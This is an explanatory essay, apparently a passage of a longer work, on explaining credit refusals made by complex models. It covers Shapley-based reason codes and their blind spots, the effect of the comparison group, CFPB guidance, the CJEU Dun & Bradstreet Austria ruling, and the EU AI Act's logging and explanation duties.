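A scorecard gives heavy card use the same points whether the applicant has a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent missed payments. Newer models often combine many small decision trees, so the effect of one factor can depend on the others. These models have no table of points showing the shortfall.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a substitute for simple subtraction in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They start with the record of an approved applicant and replace its factors one at a time with those of the refused applicant, noting how much each change raises the predicted risk. Because the result can depend on the order, they average over all orders. On a scorecard, both methods give the same shortfalls.

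*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how the method can leave out a factor worth checking. In its example, missed payments add 3 units of risk and recent applications add 2.5. High card use and a short credit history add 4 units, but only when they occur together. Whichever of these two comes second in the order gets all 4 units and the other gets none, so each averages 2, less than either of the other factors.

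| Factor | Averaged share of the risk | Drop in risk if this factor alone were fine |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | **3** | 3 |
| Recent applications | **2.5** | 2.5 |
| High card use | 2 | **4** |
| Short credit history | 2 | **4** |

A letter with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. Suppose the applicant is 3.5 units over the lender's limit and the card-use figure is a clerical error. Correcting that figure would get her the loan, but the letter gives her no reason to check it.

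Ranking factors by the last column would fix this case but break others. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice has to be justified by the purpose of the letter, because the mathematics can't justify it. That seems right, and it means "faithful" alone is too loose a standard for a regulator to enforce.

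The comparison group matters for complex models too. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and explained the same refusals twice. They compared each refused applicant first with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, then with those the model treated as most similar to the applicant. One applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit. His main contributions to the gap were:

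| Factor | Compared with a random sample | Compared with similar applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | **+1.87** | +0.61 |
| Card debt | −0.07 | **+1.14** |
| Length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |

The random sample also used 53% of its card limits on average, so card debt hardly distinguished the applicant from that group. The similar applicants had all missed payments, but used only 27% of their limits. Both comparisons used the same applicant and the same model.

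Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the shift was large, but across all their simulated refusals, changing the comparison group still changed the main reason 32% of the time. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, with the same comparison group, changed it only about 7% of the time. Real lenders' figures could differ, but a more accurate model evidently wouldn't settle which reason is the main one. A lender would also have trouble arguing that two methods give "substantially similar" results when they disagree on about a third of refusals.

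The last row of the table shows a different way that a correct reason can mislead. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, and in the first comparison this counted against him, because the researchers had designed the simulation so that newer customers with high card use were safer. A letter could correctly list "length of credit history" as his second reason, but he would almost certainly take it to mean that his history was too short.

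### The guidance of 2022 and 2023

As lenders adopted such models, the CFPB (2022) said that companies must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if they rely on complex algorithms. The CFPB (2023) added that lenders using AI may not just tick a common reason from the checklist in its sample forms if that reason doesn't accurately and specifically identify why they refused credit. Shanklin and colleagues write that the duty to give accurate reasons applies "undiminished" to complex algorithms.

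Neither document is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, reports that the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents.

Shanklin and colleagues, writing in November 2026, report that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation of Regulation B, and that a 2026 change to the regulation left the notice requirements in place. A lender with a complex model must therefore still give accurate, specific reasons, but it no longer has the regulator's explicit statement that the checklist is no safe harbour.

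### A phone contract for €10 a month

European law gives people a broader right, but one Austrian customer, identified in the judgment as CK, spent years trying to use it. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

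The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had scored CK. The company objected that the information was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. CK then tried to have that ruling enforced, but the City of Vienna refused, saying the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling. She went to court again. A court-appointed expert said that CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said the company should also list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

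In 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Its questions came down to these:

- What must an explanation contain to count as "meaningful information about the logic involved"?
- Must it be detailed enough for the person to check that it is true?
- What happens if checking it would reveal trade secrets or other people's data?
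- May Austrian law generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result, even if the calculation is complex, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. CK is also entitled to be told why the score she received differed from the one that led to the refusal.

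However, the company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation is meant to let people exercise their other rights, which include giving their own view, contesting the decision and having a human review it, and a formula they can't follow doesn't help them do that. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

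Such a what-if would show Mr Novak that fixing his two main reasons was not enough, which reason codes leave out. Even if he brought both his card use and his payment history up to the average of people who just passed, he would score only 175. A what-if also reveals less of the formula. But the company chooses which change to describe, and it could choose one that is true but useless, such as being ten years older.

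When a company claims trade secrecy, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. The Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases is incompatible with the GDPR. The GDPR's approach is sensible because the customer gets an account she can follow, and the authority or court can demand the formula and check that the account is true. CK could tell that her account was wrong only because she had been refused despite a good score. If the score had been bad, "equal weighting" would have looked like an ordinary explanation.

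The judgment interprets the law but doesn't decide CK's case, which went back to Vienna more than five years after she had won there.

### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. Three articles matter here:

- **Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how it has operated and spot risks.
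- **Article 13** requires developers to make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. They must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations, among other things.
- **Article 86** gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation from the organisation that made it. The explanation has to cover the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

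Articles 12 and 13 were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late.

Article 86's starting date is less clear. The article is in a later chapter, which appears to keep the general starting date of 2 August 2026, and the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists no change to it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems have been postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market at the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore keep an old scoring model outside the Act for years by not changing its design significantly.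 For a customer refused credit in December 2026, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

### What a rule trace would satisfy

If explicit rules made the credit decision, the lender could record which rules led to each refusal. This record would help the lender meet most of these duties but would fully satisfy few of them.

| Duty | What the trace provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
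| Principal reasons (Regulation B) | The factors and their effects | A defensible way to rank them |
| Explanation (GDPR) | The logic actually applied | A short version that the customer can follow |
| Logging (Article 12) | A record of each decision | Faults, and changes to the system |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Examples of how the rules work | Accuracy and limitations of the system as a whole |
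| Explanation (Article 86) | The main elements of the decision | The AI's role alongside any human judgment |

A full trace also resembles the step-by-step description that the Court of Justice found inadequate, most obviously when the model is made of decision trees. The exact trace of such a model is the path that the applicant's record took through every tree, which could contain thousands of comparisons. An expert could re-run the decision from it, but the customer needs a summary. Writing one requires the same choices about comparison groups and shared effects on which the methods above differ.

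The trace is better suited to the authority or court that has to check the summary. With the trace, the model version and the original data, an outsider could check whether "equal weighting" was true without relying on the company's word. If the lender instead fitted simple rules to the model afterwards, the outsider would be checking those rules rather than the model that made the decision.

### Can people use the reasons?

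The case for reason codes rests largely on what they are meant to do. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress wanted the codes to discourage discrimination, show applicants where they had fallen short and help them correct mistakes. Their paper examines whether one method serves these purposes but doesn't study what refused applicants do with the letters they receive. In experiments on other systems, people who felt better informed by rules did not make better decisions, which is a reason for caution.

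Reason codes are probably most useful for finding errors, as long as the right factor is listed. An applicant who sees "missed payments" but has never missed one has reason to check her credit record. But a code gives the factor's name but not its value. If a lender has recorded a card balance of $9,000 instead of $900, the applicant sees only "card use", and if she does use her card a lot, she may simply accept it.

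*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. The applicant could then see the $9,000 even if card use was not among the main reasons for the refusal. This is clearly better than a list of four phrases for correcting facts, though somebody with a long record may still need the phrases to know where to start.

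Reason codes are less useful as a guide to improvement. They do not show how much a factor has to change or whether changing it would be enough. They do not even have to show the direction of the change, as in the case of the man with the 24-year credit history.

Reason codes are weakest against discrimination. The duty to give reasons can deter a lender that would otherwise refuse people because of their race, since it would have to lie in writing, but it does little to stop a lender from using a factor that stands in for race. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as such proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A letter that lists "rental history" would be accurate, and the applicant could confirm every entry in the record without learning that the factor mostly excludes people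 of her race. The 2026 change to Regulation B also removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results, whatever the lender intended. To find a proxy, an investigator has to compare the records and outcomes of many applicants, which only the lender has.
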